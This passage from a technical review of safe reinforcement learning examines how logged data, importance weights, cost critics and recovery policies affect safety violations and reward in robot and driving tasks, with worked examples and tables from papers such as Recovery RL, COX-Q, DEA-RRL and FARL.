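Importance weights can correct the logged costs if the logged policy's action probabilities are known. The current policy overtakes six times as often as the logged drivers did, so each logged overtaking episode gets a weight of 6. The corrected average cost of the log is 0.1 × 6 × 50 = 30, which matches the current policy's average cost.

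The balance heuristic corrects samples from several policies with less extreme weights. It divides the current policy's probability by the average probability across all the policies that supplied the data. In an equal mixture, the average probability of overtaking is 35%, so every overtaking episode, logged or new, gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.35 ≈ 1.71. The estimate is still 0.35 × 1.71 × 50 = 30, but no episode has a weight of 6.

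A third option is to clip the ratios, as PPO does in its policy updates. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a logged overtaking episode gets a weight of only 1.2. The table compares these options for a batch of 50 logged and 50 new episodes. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate.

| Estimate of the current policy's cost | Average result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
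| New episodes only | 30 | 3.5 |
| Uncorrected mixture | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| Mixture with importance weights | 30 | 6.6 |
| Mixture with the balance heuristic | 30 | 3.5 |
| Mixture with clipped weights | 18 | 2.1 |

The two wrong estimates vary least, so an engineer who chose the most stable estimate would choose a wrong one. Clipping removes almost none of the bias. Ordinary importance weights give the right average, but here their estimate is less precise than one that ignores the log. Even the balance heuristic gains nothing from the 50 logged episodes, because only about five of them contain overtaking. Logged episodes would help more if the two policies were similar.

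Another approach is to keep the new policy so close to the logged one that their costs cannot differ much. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, do this with DRCORL, an offline method. A diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, first learns to imitate the logged actions, and a penalty then keeps the new policy near this imitation. They prove that

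C(new policy) ≤ C(logged policy) + (c_max + γA) × √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

where c_max is the largest possible cost of one step, A measures how much the two policies' actions differ in their effect on cost, and ε bounds the KL divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how far their action probabilities differ.

The second term allows the new policy to be less safe than the logged one, although Guo and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that it is at least as safe. The allowance is also very large. If c_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, a divergence of 0.01 allows an additional cost of about 1,400 even when A is 0, but the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. Guaranteeing that a logged cost of 5 rises to no more than 20 would require a divergence of about one millionth. The theorem supports staying close to the log in principle, but an operator cannot use it to decide how close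 to stay.

### Reusing recent samples in PPO

On-policy methods such as PPO normally discard their data after each round of updates. PPO can make several updates with the same data because it weights each sample by a ratio, the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent collected the sample. The contribution of the sample is

min(ratio × A, clipped ratio × A)

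where A is the advantage, the estimated amount by which the action is better than the policy's average action. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a good action stops pushing its own probability up once the ratio passes 1.2.

Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, extended this to samples from the last two, four or eight rounds. These samples are replayed from the same training run, so the study used no logged data. They tested ordinary ratios and the balance heuristic, and neither was consistently better. They also checked whether any benefit came from the older data or from the additional updates.

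The table shows the final reward on four simulated robot tasks, averaged over ten runs. In the two reuse columns, the agent used the balance heuristic and made as many updates as ordinary PPO, but with larger batches.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | PPO with four times as many passes over new data | Data from four rounds | Data from eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.35 | −6.76 | −4.01 | −3.96 |
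| Walker2d | 2,430 | 682 | 3,810 | 2,990 |
| Hopper | 2,530 | 1,190 | 2,920 | 2,910 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,330 | 4,840 | 5,780 | 5,240 |

Using four rounds of data improved the result on every task. Making four times as many passes over the newest data was much worse on three tasks, so additional updates cannot explain the gain. Increasing from four rounds to eight helped only on Reacher, the simplest task.

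Reuse could also lower performance. When Montenegro and colleagues kept the batch size at 64 on Hopper and reused data from eight rounds, each batch had only eight new samples and the agent made 2,560 updates per round instead of 320. Its final reward fell to about 2,120, below that of ordinary PPO. They suspect that the advantage estimates were outdated, there was too little new data, and the policies had drifted too far apart. In their theorems, too, the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the policies that supplied the data become more different, and no update to the current policy can reverse this.

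A log from human drivers is therefore much harder to use than data from the last few rounds. In the overtaking example, a logged overtaking episode already has a ratio of 6. If its advantage is positive, the clipped term applies and the episode has no effect on the policy. If its advantage is negative, the minimum selects the unclipped term, 6 × A, and the episode moves the policy strongly away from overtaking. The policy could therefore still learn from a logged accident but not from a logged success. This asymmetry could also make the policy unstable if the recorded advantage is wrong.

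Montenegro and colleagues train the critic only on the newest data, because the old returns came from earlier policies. For the same reason, the multiplier should be updated using only the newest data. Their experiments had no costs, so they do not show whether reusing old data would make it harder to stay within a cost limit.

### Mixed data in a cost critic

A critic trained with Bellman updates estimates the current policy's cost, not an average of the two policies' costs. In the overtaking example, it learns from either source that overtaking has a cost of 50 and staying behind has a cost of 0. Weighting these by the current policy's probabilities gives the correct expected cost, 0.6 × 50 = 30, even if every sample came from the log.

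When an update mixes logged and new samples, its errors come mainly from actions missing from the log, such as overtaking in rain. New episodes reduce these errors only if the agent tries those actions.

A perfectly accurate critic can still mislead the multiplier if the algorithm averages its predictions over the wrong states. The limit usually applies to a whole episode, whereas a critic predicts discounted cost from a single state. Many replay methods convert one into the other with the formula

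limit for the critic = episode limit × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps. This spreads the permitted cost evenly over the episode and then discounts it. With an episode limit of 25, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the critic's limit is 2.5. Suppose the critic correctly predicts an average cost of 3.5 in the states the current policy visits and 1 in the logged states, where careful drivers kept their distance. An equal mixture of states gives 2.25, so the multiplier falls although the policy is over its limit and every prediction is correct.

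Zhou, Sekhari and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Data Enhanced On-Policy Policy Gradient with Provable Guarantees*, train a critic on both sources but treat them differently. Their critic predicts reward and minimises

average over the log of (Q(s, a) − r − γQ_old(s′, a′))² + k × average over new data of (Q(s, a) − G)²

The first term is a Bellman error, in which Q_old is the critic from the previous iteration. In the second term, G is the total reward that the agent received after taking action a in state s and then following its current policy. G does not depend on the critic's predictions, so errors in them cannot affect it. The number k sets the weight given to the new data.

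The same loss would work for cost. Suppose the Bellman target for an action is 20, because the critic underestimates a later danger, but new episodes show an average cost of 30. If both sources have the same number of samples of the action, k = 1 gives a prediction of 25 and k = 4 gives 28. If the log has no samples of the action, the prediction is 30 for any k. A larger k protects better against hidden errors in the critic, but it also gives more weight to a small and noisy sample.

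Zhou and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. If the log covers a good policy and the critic's network can represent the result of every Bellman update, the logged data can strengthen the guarantee. If the second condition fails, the algorithm keeps the usual guarantee for on-policy learning, whereas earlier hybrid methods had no guarantee.

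But the on-policy guarantee assumes the agent starts its episodes from a broad range of states and first actions, including those a good policy would reach. An episode can start with the car mid-skid in a simulator, but not on a public road. When exploration is restricted, this assumption may be harder to satisfy than the conditions on the log.

Their experiments used a simulated combination lock. At each step, one of ten hidden actions keeps the agent on the right path, and the other nine lead to a dead end it cannot leave. The reward comes only at the end. The log had 50,000 samples, and about a third of its trajectories reached the reward.

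Zhou and colleagues' method solved locks of up to 50 steps, using about 30 million online samples for the longest. RLPD solved locks of at most 15 steps, and TRPO, which used no logged data, could not solve a five-step lock. In a version where the agent saw photographs, Zhou and colleagues' method solved 30-step locks, while RLPD struggled with five-step ones. RLPD's critic had unstable errors on its online data, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Bellman updates.

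The logged data clearly made these tasks learnable, but a dead end in the simulation only ends the chance of a reward. If each dead end were an accident, an algorithm that needs millions of online samples would be unusable.

*Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) gives a later bound, also on reward regret, for hybrid methods of this kind. It divides the critic's error into a part that the log covers and a part that online exploration must reduce, much like the split behind reward-agnostic fine-tuning.

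### Replay and the cost limit

There is more evidence on replayed data than on logged data in safe reinforcement learning. Replay reduces the number of new samples needed, but it has often made the cost limit harder to meet.

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared on-policy and replay methods on five simulated navigation tasks. Over the last 20% of training, the on-policy methods met the cost limit better than replay methods that used a multiplier. They explain that multiplier methods depend heavily on accurate on-policy cost estimates.

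Their own replay method, CVPO, avoids a multiplier that creeps up and down. At each update, it calculates improved action probabilities directly:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((Q_R − λQ_C) / η)

It solves for λ and η together, so that the predicted cost is within the limit and the new probabilities stay close to the old ones. It then trains the policy to match these new probabilities.

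In a simple example, a fast action has a reward of 100 and a cost of 40, and a careful action has a reward of 90 and a cost of 20. The cost limit is 25, the old policy chooses each action half the time, and η is 10. With λ = 1.05, the scores (reward − λ × cost) are 58 and 69, so the careful action becomes e^(11/η) = e^1.1 ≈ 3 times as likely as the fast one. The predicted cost is then 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25, which equals the limit. CVPO finds this λ in one calculation, whereas with an ordinary multiplier the policy would swing between the two actions. The calculation still relies on the cost critic, so if the critic underestimates the fast action's cost, λ will be too low.

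CVPO kept to the limit better than most other methods and reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations than on-policy methods. Liu, Cen and colleagues count both fewer interactions and fewer violations as sample efficiency, so this reduction does not show whether each episode was safer.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, identify two reasons why replay methods still exceed their cost limits: the cost critic tends to underestimate cost, and exploration does not take cost into account. Their method, COX-Q, addresses both problems.

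To address the first problem, COX-Q trains five cost critics, each of which predicts a range of possible total costs instead of one average. On some tasks, it discards the lowest predictions before computing the training targets, which raises the cost estimates.

For the second, COX-Q limits how far exploration may depart from the current policy. Exploration shifts the policy's action in a direction that should raise the reward. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, COX-Q first adjusts that direction so that, by the critics' estimates, it does not raise the cost or lower the reward. It then sets the size of the shift. Suppose the limit is 20, the predicted cost is 16 and a full shift would add 8. COX-Q makes half the shift, which brings the predicted cost to exactly 20. If the predicted cost is already over 20 and the shift would raise it further, COX-Q does not shift the action.

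These rules fail if the critic is wrong, so COX-Q adds a check that does not depend on it. It averages the actual cost of recent transitions, which come from policies close to the current one, and reduces the maximum shift when that average is too high. (The printed formula would increase the shift instead, apparently because of a sign error.) Adding a log to the replay buffer would not affect this check, as long as the average still included only recent online transitions.

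On four tasks in which simulated robots must keep below a set speed, COX-Q kept its cost near or below the limit for most of training. The main text gives that limit as 5 per episode and the appendix as 25, so it is unclear how strict the test was. On five navigation tasks, where costs are rare, the critics underestimated cost early on, and the agent exceeded the limit both in training and in tests. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that this underestimation, more than the exploration rule, is the main obstacle when costs are rare. A log that includes accidents might help, but they did not test one.

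They also trained agents for 512,000 steps in each of three driving scenarios: overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction. The table gives totals across all three. Training events are collisions and departures from the road after the first 5,120 steps. Test events also include serious traffic violations. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within a minute.

| Method | Data | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test runs | Timeouts in tests |
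|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | on-policy | 14,179 | 933 | 0 |
| SACLag | replay | 5,290 | 330 | 2 |
| CAL | replay, cautious cost critic | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | replay, optimistic exploration | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | replay, limited exploration | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

The on-policy method did worst on both measures, the opposite of the 2022 finding. Liu, Cen and colleagues compared policies near the end of training, while the driving agents all trained for the same number of steps, which may have been too few for on-policy learning.

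COX-Q had 45% fewer unsafe events than CAL in the tests but 16% more during training, where it had more than CAL in all three scenarios. On these figures, COX-Q is the better choice if training takes place in a simulator, but CAL might be better if it takes place on a road. ORAC looks safe in tests partly because its car often failed to complete the overtaking task, timing out in 887 of 2,000 runs.

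Each driving result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Li, Kooij and Spaan also switched off the check on recent costs for these scenarios, because they had set the limit at almost zero and the check would have reduced exploration to nothing. The driving results therefore support the adjusted direction of exploration, but they do not test the part of COX-Q that relies on measured costs.

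## Safety critics and recovery policies trained on logs

COX-Q's cost critics underestimated rare costs early in training. Recovery RL, a 2020 method for robots, instead trains its safety critic on logged violations before the agent takes any action. It uses the same log to train a recovery policy, which steers the agent away from violations.

### How Recovery RL works

The safety critic Q uses the usual Bellman target for cost with an extra factor, 1 − c:

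c + (1 − c) × γ × (average of Q(s′, a′))

A violation ends the episode. The cost c is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, so the extra factor removes everything after a violation.

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a red block out of a cluster without toppling the other blocks. Let γ = 0.75 and the risk threshold be 0.25. No block has toppled, so c is 0. The task policy proposes a sideways push. In the state after the push, half of the agent's likely actions have a predicted risk of 0.8 and half have a predicted risk of 0.2, for an average of 0.5. The target for the push is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If the critic has learned this value, the push exceeds the threshold and the recovery policy takes over. It might raise the arm instead, which leads to a state with an average risk of 0.1 and therefore has a risk of 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.

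The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the critic and the recovery policy on the log.
2. Let the task policy, which considers only reward, propose an action.
3. Take that action if its predicted risk is at or below the threshold. Otherwise take the recovery policy's action.
4. Store the result twice. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action that the robot took, and the task policy learns from the action that it proposed.
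5. Update all three, and return to step 2.

Storing the proposed action teaches the task policy that proposing the push leads to a raised arm and no reward. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

The critic's buffer starts with the log and grows with new experience, so later updates use both. The method trains two safety critics and uses the higher prediction to guard against underestimating risk. The recovery policy can be model-free or model-based. The model-free version is a network trained to choose the action with the lowest predicted risk. The model-based version learns how actions change the state, simulates sequences of actions and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk.

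### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues did ten training runs on each of six simulated tasks. In two, a point robot moves past obstacles. Two more are mazes, one of which the agent sees only as images. The last two are the red-block task and a version of it with a second arm moving through the workspace. The team also trained a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The robot worked from camera images, and each method had three runs.

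The Recovery RL paper scored each method by (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), counted over all of training. By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on a physical robot.

The score does not distinguish faster learning from safer learning. An agent with 399 successes and 39 violations scores 10, and either 799 successes or 19 violations would raise its score to 20. The score is also unstable when violations are rare, because a single violation halves the score of an agent that had none. The separate counts show more clearly where Recovery RL improved. On most tasks the other methods succeeded about as often but caused many more violations, so the gain was mainly in safety. With the moving arm, however, another method succeeded more often than Recovery RL.

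Four of the six comparison methods used the same kind of safety critic, pretrained on the same log, and so did the next best method on the surgical robot. These methods put the predicted risk into the training objective of a single policy, mostly through a Lagrange multiplier. The 2-to-20-fold gain therefore shows that a separate recovery policy is a better way to use the critic, but it does not measure the value of the log.

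### What pretraining contributed

The ablations on the red-block task show more directly how much the log contributed. Recovery RL did much worse when the critic and recovery policy were not pretrained. Its performance dropped far less when both were pretrained but not updated online, so the log evidently contained most of the information needed to train them.

The main experiments used a log of 20,000 transitions, of which 363 contained a violation. Results were still good with 1,000 transitions and deteriorated only below that. If the smaller log had the same share of violations, about 18 violations were enough.

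Every method also received 1,000 transitions of successful lifting to start its reward critic, so a head start on the task does not explain these differences. But the ablation removed pretraining from both the safety critic and the recovery policy, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the violations and how much from learning how the arm and blocks move. The log also suited the task unusually well, because Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded it by steering the gripper towards the red block and adding random movements once it was close, where a robot learning to lift the block would go wrong.

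### Filtering actions without a recovery policy

A safety critic can also filter actions without a recovery policy. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic where failures are tolerable and then uses it on a more dangerous task. The agent draws several actions from its policy, discards those above the risk threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky action.

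Their data come from the agent's own earlier training, but they identify a problem that also affects logs. The critic's update uses the next recorded action, so if a poor policy produced the record, the critic may rate a safe action as dangerous because an unsafe one followed it. They therefore train the critic on recent episodes in which the filter was already active. The critic still needs examples of danger, so during this phase they choose actions just below the filter's threshold.

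In one simulated test, a four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then to run at 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. A simulated hand learning to turn a cube dropped it least often with the filter, but performed the task better without the filter.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk threshold if the critic is exact and the earlier data cover the states and actions of the new task. Coverage is doubtful when the new task requires the robot to move faster than it has before. Srinivasan and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for future work.

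Conservative Safety Critics, the method of Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deals with unfamiliar actions by overestimating risk. It adds the following term to the critic's Bellman error:

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions)

Minimising this term raises the predicted risk of actions that are likely under the policy but absent from the data, much as CPQ raises the cost of unlogged actions. The agent then redraws any action whose predicted risk is above the threshold, up to 100 times.

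The threshold itself depends on on-policy data:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − failure rate in the last round)

With γ = 0.9, a permitted failure rate of 10% and a measured rate of 4%, the threshold is (1 − 0.9) × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.006. If the measured rate rises to 12%, the threshold becomes negative, so no action can pass and the agent takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk. New failures therefore tighten the filter before the critic has been trained on them.

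Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier approaches to safe exploration. Its data buffer can start with a log but doesn't have to. They point out that purely online training can't avoid failures entirely.

### Dead ends and recoverable danger

A safety critic can be accurate and still block too many actions, depending on whose behaviour it predicts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, compare the agent to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads and decides they are too dangerous. If an instructor could take over in time, the learner could keep practising on them.

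Their method, DEA-RRL, therefore trains the critic to predict what would happen if the recovery policy took control straight after the proposed action. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall in a row of cells, a car at distance 4 and speed 3 can stop only by braking three times in a row. A novice who brakes half the time would crash with a probability of at least 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, so a critic that predicts crashes under the novice's control would block any action leading to that state. A recovery policy that always brakes would never crash from there, so DEA-RRL would allow the action. DEA-RRL would block any action leading to distance 3 and speed 3, because that state is outside the viability kernel. Zhang and colleagues call such states dead ends.

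Thananjeyan and colleagues define their critic for the task and recovery policies acting together, so the two methods differ less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. But an untrained task policy still chooses many of the actions their critic has to predict.

If the same action always has the same result and every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, a threshold of γ^H blocks every action that enters a dead end. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the threshold is about 0.35. If the recovery policy is also optimal, the threshold blocks nothing else. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an exact critic. In practice, they use a lower threshold to allow for errors.

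The critic and recovery policy were trained on a log of two million transitions. Half came from the replay buffer of SAC, a standard replay method, trained without constraints. The other half came from random actions, added because SAC's failures tended to resemble one another. Only the 100 transitions leading up to each violation were kept.

This selection can exaggerate risk when outcomes are random. Suppose a manoeuvre leads to a crash 10% of the time. The log keeps all the crashes but loses most of the harmless attempts, so the manoeuvre looks much riskier than it is. If outcomes are deterministic, each remaining transition still shows the true result of its action.

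The table gives violations during training and the reward of the final policy on five simulated navigation tasks. SAC had no log.

| Task | Violations: SAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL | Reward: SAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
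| CarGoal1 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Both methods that used logged data had between 81% and 98% fewer violations than SAC. Recovery RL gave up most of its reward on the harder tasks to achieve this, while DEA-RRL usually kept its reward. DEA-RRL was sometimes less safe than Recovery RL. On CarGoal1, 9.1% of its test episodes ended in a violation, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL.

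Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained critic and recovery policy improve safety apart from any effect on learning speed, by attaching them to a SAC policy that had finished training. On PointGoal1, the SAC policy alone had a violation in 75% of test episodes. With DEA-RRL's components it had none in 500 episodes, and its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. With Recovery RL's components it had a violation in 12% of episodes, and its reward fell to 5.5. Recovery RL intervened in 55% of steps, twice as often as DEA-RRL.

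The task policy was the same throughout, so the improvement in safety came from the log and how each method used it. The conditions were favourable, however, because half of the log also came from SAC and so would have covered the behaviour of a SAC policy much better than that of an unfamiliar one.

### Failure-Aware RL

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies recovery policies to robots that already have some skill. Its method, FARL, starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and improves it with online PPO. The goal is to prevent failures that need a person to intervene, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

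Successful demonstrations in the log train the task policy. Recovery demonstrations, which show how to get out of a near-failure, train the recovery policy. Successful and failure demonstrations together train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and whether a failure occurs.

Before each action, the world model simulates the next H steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted failures, discounted by γ per step. Suppose H is 3, γ is 0.9 and the predictions from the present step onward are 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.4. The total is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 0.4 ≈ 0.39. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over.

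The world model and recovery policy stay fixed during online training, but the predicted risk changes with the task policy because each simulation uses the current task policy. The predicted risk does not include dangers more than H steps away.

Unlike Recovery RL, FARL trains the task policy on the action the robot took, even when the recovery policy chose it. PPO treats these samples as on-policy, although strictly they are not. Li, Lei and colleagues argue that replacing risky actions with recovery actions speeds up learning. For example, if 10% of the task policy's proposed actions are risky, and safe actions have an average advantage 2 higher than risky ones, replacing the risky ones should raise the expected advantage by about 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, less a small loss when recovery fails.

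This assumes that safe actions are also more rewarding, which is often false in the problems safe reinforcement learning exists to solve. It also requires the recovery policy's actions to be as useful as safe actions in general. For example, a robot that freezes whenever it is in danger could be perfectly safe but learn nothing about its task.

The simulated tests used four tasks in which a robot arm pushes or kicks an object, with a million steps of online training. FARL had on average 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than Uni-O4, which does the same kind of fine-tuning without a critic or recovery policy. Li, Lei and colleagues also replaced FARL's components one at a time. The table shows how many episodes had a failure.

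| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner as the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most with the rolling ball, where Recovery RL's critic led to 92% more failures. On Obstructed Push, FARL's standard deviation was 711, so the difference may be due to chance. The planner used the same world model but had no recovery demonstrations, which suggests that examples of escaping danger are useful even when examples of failure are available.

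Three standard constrained methods, fine-tuned from the same starting policy, earned far less reward than FARL. For example, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 421 on Bounded Push, compared with 4,594 for FARL. Li, Lei and colleagues report only rewards for this comparison, so it does not show whether those methods were less safe than FARL.

FARL was also tested on a real Franka Panda arm, which trained for 50 episodes on each of three tasks. The arm pushed an object treated as fragile around a wall, pushed an object past a flower that a person kept moving, and kicked a ball across uneven artificial turf. FARL had 73.1% fewer failures than Uni-O4, counted in steps rather than episodes.

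The FARL abstract also reports an 11.3% average improvement in performance, which the reward figures show is FARL's gain over its own starting point. The same calculation for Uni-O4 gives 15%. FARL finished with a higher reward than Uni-O4 on two of the three tasks, but it had also started higher on all three. The real-robot results are good evidence that the log made learning safer, but little evidence that it made learning faster.

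### Missed dangers and false alarms

A safety critic trained on a log is still exposed to distribution shift. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active for any of Recovery RL's violations, so the critic had flagged none of them. The log held 6,000 transitions with 649 violations, but the critic had to estimate risk from camera images. In the simulated red-block task, the recovery policy was active in at least 95% of violations. There the critic had flagged the danger, but either too late or in a situation that the recovery policy could not handle.

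Online updates can correct a safety critic's missed dangers but rarely its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues criticise Recovery RL for this, because its restrictions prevent it from collecting the data that would correct its critic. They still freeze their own critic, as FARL does, because changing the filter during training also changes the task the policy is trying to learn. Freezing the critic leaves both kinds of error uncorrected, but an engineer could at least monitor disagreement within a group of critics, which *Guardian* uses to measure uncertainty as online data are added to the log.

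The threshold is another source of error, because discounted risk combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. In the simulated maze, Recovery RL used γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15. A collision that is certain to happen in two steps has a discounted risk of 0.5² = 0.25 and triggers recovery, but one three steps away has a risk of 0.125 and does not. Small risks can also accumulate without triggering recovery. If every step has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of a violation over 100 steps is 63%, but the discounted risk is only about 0.01, far below the threshold.

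Raising γ makes the critic account for risks further in the future, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a value spreads the predicted risk over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states become hard to distinguish. Lowering the threshold has a similar drawback. In a test by Srinivasan and colleagues, an agent with a threshold of 0.2 crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits, while an agent with a threshold of 0.05 took a longer route around them.

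Random actions gave Zhang and colleagues a wider variety of failures for their critic, but they are less useful for training a recovery policy because they rarely include a good way out of danger. In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a recovery policy and a task policy entirely offline. Because random data made it hard for the recovery policy to learn safe actions, they train it only on trajectories that entered the forbidden zone and still reached the goal. Even so, on a task where a robot carries an object past an obstacle, the average cost rose from 0.87 to 2.5, above the limit of 1.5, as the share of random data in the full log rose from zero to 90%.

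### Violations made while collecting the log

The training counts exclude the violations in the log. People caused most of these violations deliberately. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly guided the tip towards the nearest obstacle. Li, Lei and colleagues steered their robot by remote control into failures it seemed likely to cause by itself. They recorded between 40 and 80 demonstrations, apparently of each kind, and then trained for only 50 episodes per task. If each failure demonstration contained one failure, collecting the log may have caused more failures than it prevented in that training run.

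A log reduces the total number of violations only if

training runs × (violations per run without the log − violations per run with it) > violations in the log

On PointGoal1, DEA-RRL avoided about 12,100 of SAC's 12,375 violations. If an engineer had to run SAC once to produce the log, that run would cause slightly more violations than one protected run avoids, but fewer than two avoid. The critic and recovery policy can realistically be reused because they do not depend on the reward, and Zhang and colleagues showed that they can protect policies trained in other ways. Both the critic and the recovery policy would need new data if the robot or its surroundings changed.

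The inequality treats all violations as equally harmful, but the main defence of deliberate collection is that some do less harm than others. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that collecting violations under human supervision leads to fewer uncontrolled ones later. If a staged collision does a tenth of the damage of an uncontrolled one, 600 staged collisions do as much damage as 60 uncontrolled ones, and a log that prevents 30 uncontrolled collisions per run offsets that damage after two runs. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting failures in simulation or while the robot moves slowly. They also mention using existing records of car accidents, which requires no new harm.

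However, logs collected more safely may be less like the dangerous situations the agent will face. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 6 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, but 56 cm from 1.5 m/s. A critic trained only on slow collisions may therefore predict danger much too late. Accident records include fast collisions but few successful escapes, which a recovery policy needs.

People can demonstrate escapes from danger without causing a failure. *SEVI* (2026), a method for real robots, trains its recovery policy on 200 remote-controlled trajectories recorded close to the point of failure. The policy can learn from such demonstrations how to move away from danger, but if none of them ends in failure, the critic needs another source to learn where the danger begins.

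## Fine-tuning a policy trained on a log

Recovery RL and DEA-RRL use a log to restrain a task policy that learns online. Offline-to-online training instead trains the task policy itself, first on the log alone and then on new episodes. In practice, a policy trained offline can learn more slowly in the online phase than one that starts from random parameters, even if it already keeps within the cost limit.

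In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Chen, Wei and colleagues explain why and propose a remedy called Marvel. Unlike FARL, which also fine-tunes a pretrained policy, Marvel has no recovery policy to take over in danger.

### Why a safe policy can be a poor start

Chen and colleagues train most of their offline policies with CPQ, which raises the predicted cost of actions missing from the log. They then fine-tune with SAC-Lagrangian, an online replay method with a Lagrange multiplier. In one of their tasks, BallCircle, a simulated ball must roll in a circle while keeping its cost to at most 20 per episode.

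The offline policy earned a reward of 166.0 at a cost of 11.0. After 100 updates of direct fine-tuning, its reward had fallen by two-thirds to 54.7, and its cost had fallen to 0.0, leaving its cost allowance unused. An agent with no pretraining earned 170.8 after the same number of updates, but at a cost of 88.9.

Chen and colleagues blame the critics and the multiplier. Most logged transitions have no cost, so the offline cost critic predicts almost no cost for logged actions, while pessimism makes it predict a high cost for unlogged ones. The agent therefore stays close to the logged actions and doesn't collect the data that would correct the critic.

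The cost critic cannot be the whole explanation, because when the measured cost is 0 and the limit is 20, the multiplier falls to 0 and predicted cost no longer affects the policy update. CPQ's filter also distorts the reward critic. If the predicted cost of a harmless shortcut is too high, the reward critic gives earlier actions no credit for leading to it, and that error remains after the multiplier reaches 0.

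Fine-tuning also needs a starting value for the multiplier, and offline training may not provide a suitable one. CPQ's policy update has no multiplier. BEAR-Lagrangian, another offline method, does have one, but in BallCircle it ended at about 1,500, whereas online training needed about 0.65. An offline multiplier responds to predicted cost, so it keeps rising while the prediction is above the limit, regardless of the policy's actual cost.

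Ordinary updates correct such a gap slowly. With a step size of 0.0001, the learning rate that Chen and colleagues list, an agent with no cost would lower the multiplier by 0.002 per update. Getting from 1,500 to 0.65 would take about 750,000 updates, but the BallCircle runs had 500. Starting from 0 is less likely to slow learning, but it isn't safer for people near the agent. If the cost stayed at 88.9, the multiplier would need about 94 updates to reach 0.65, and each update follows three new episodes.

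### Re-evaluating the critics on the log

Marvel corrects the critics before the agent acts, in a step that Chen and colleagues call value pre-alignment. It holds the offline policy π₀ fixed and runs a form of fitted Q evaluation on the log, starting from the pretrained critics:

target for Q_R(s, a) = r + γ × average of [Q_R(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′ | s′)]

target for Q_C(s, a) = c + γ × average of [Q_C(s′, a′) − α_C log π₀(a′ | s′)]

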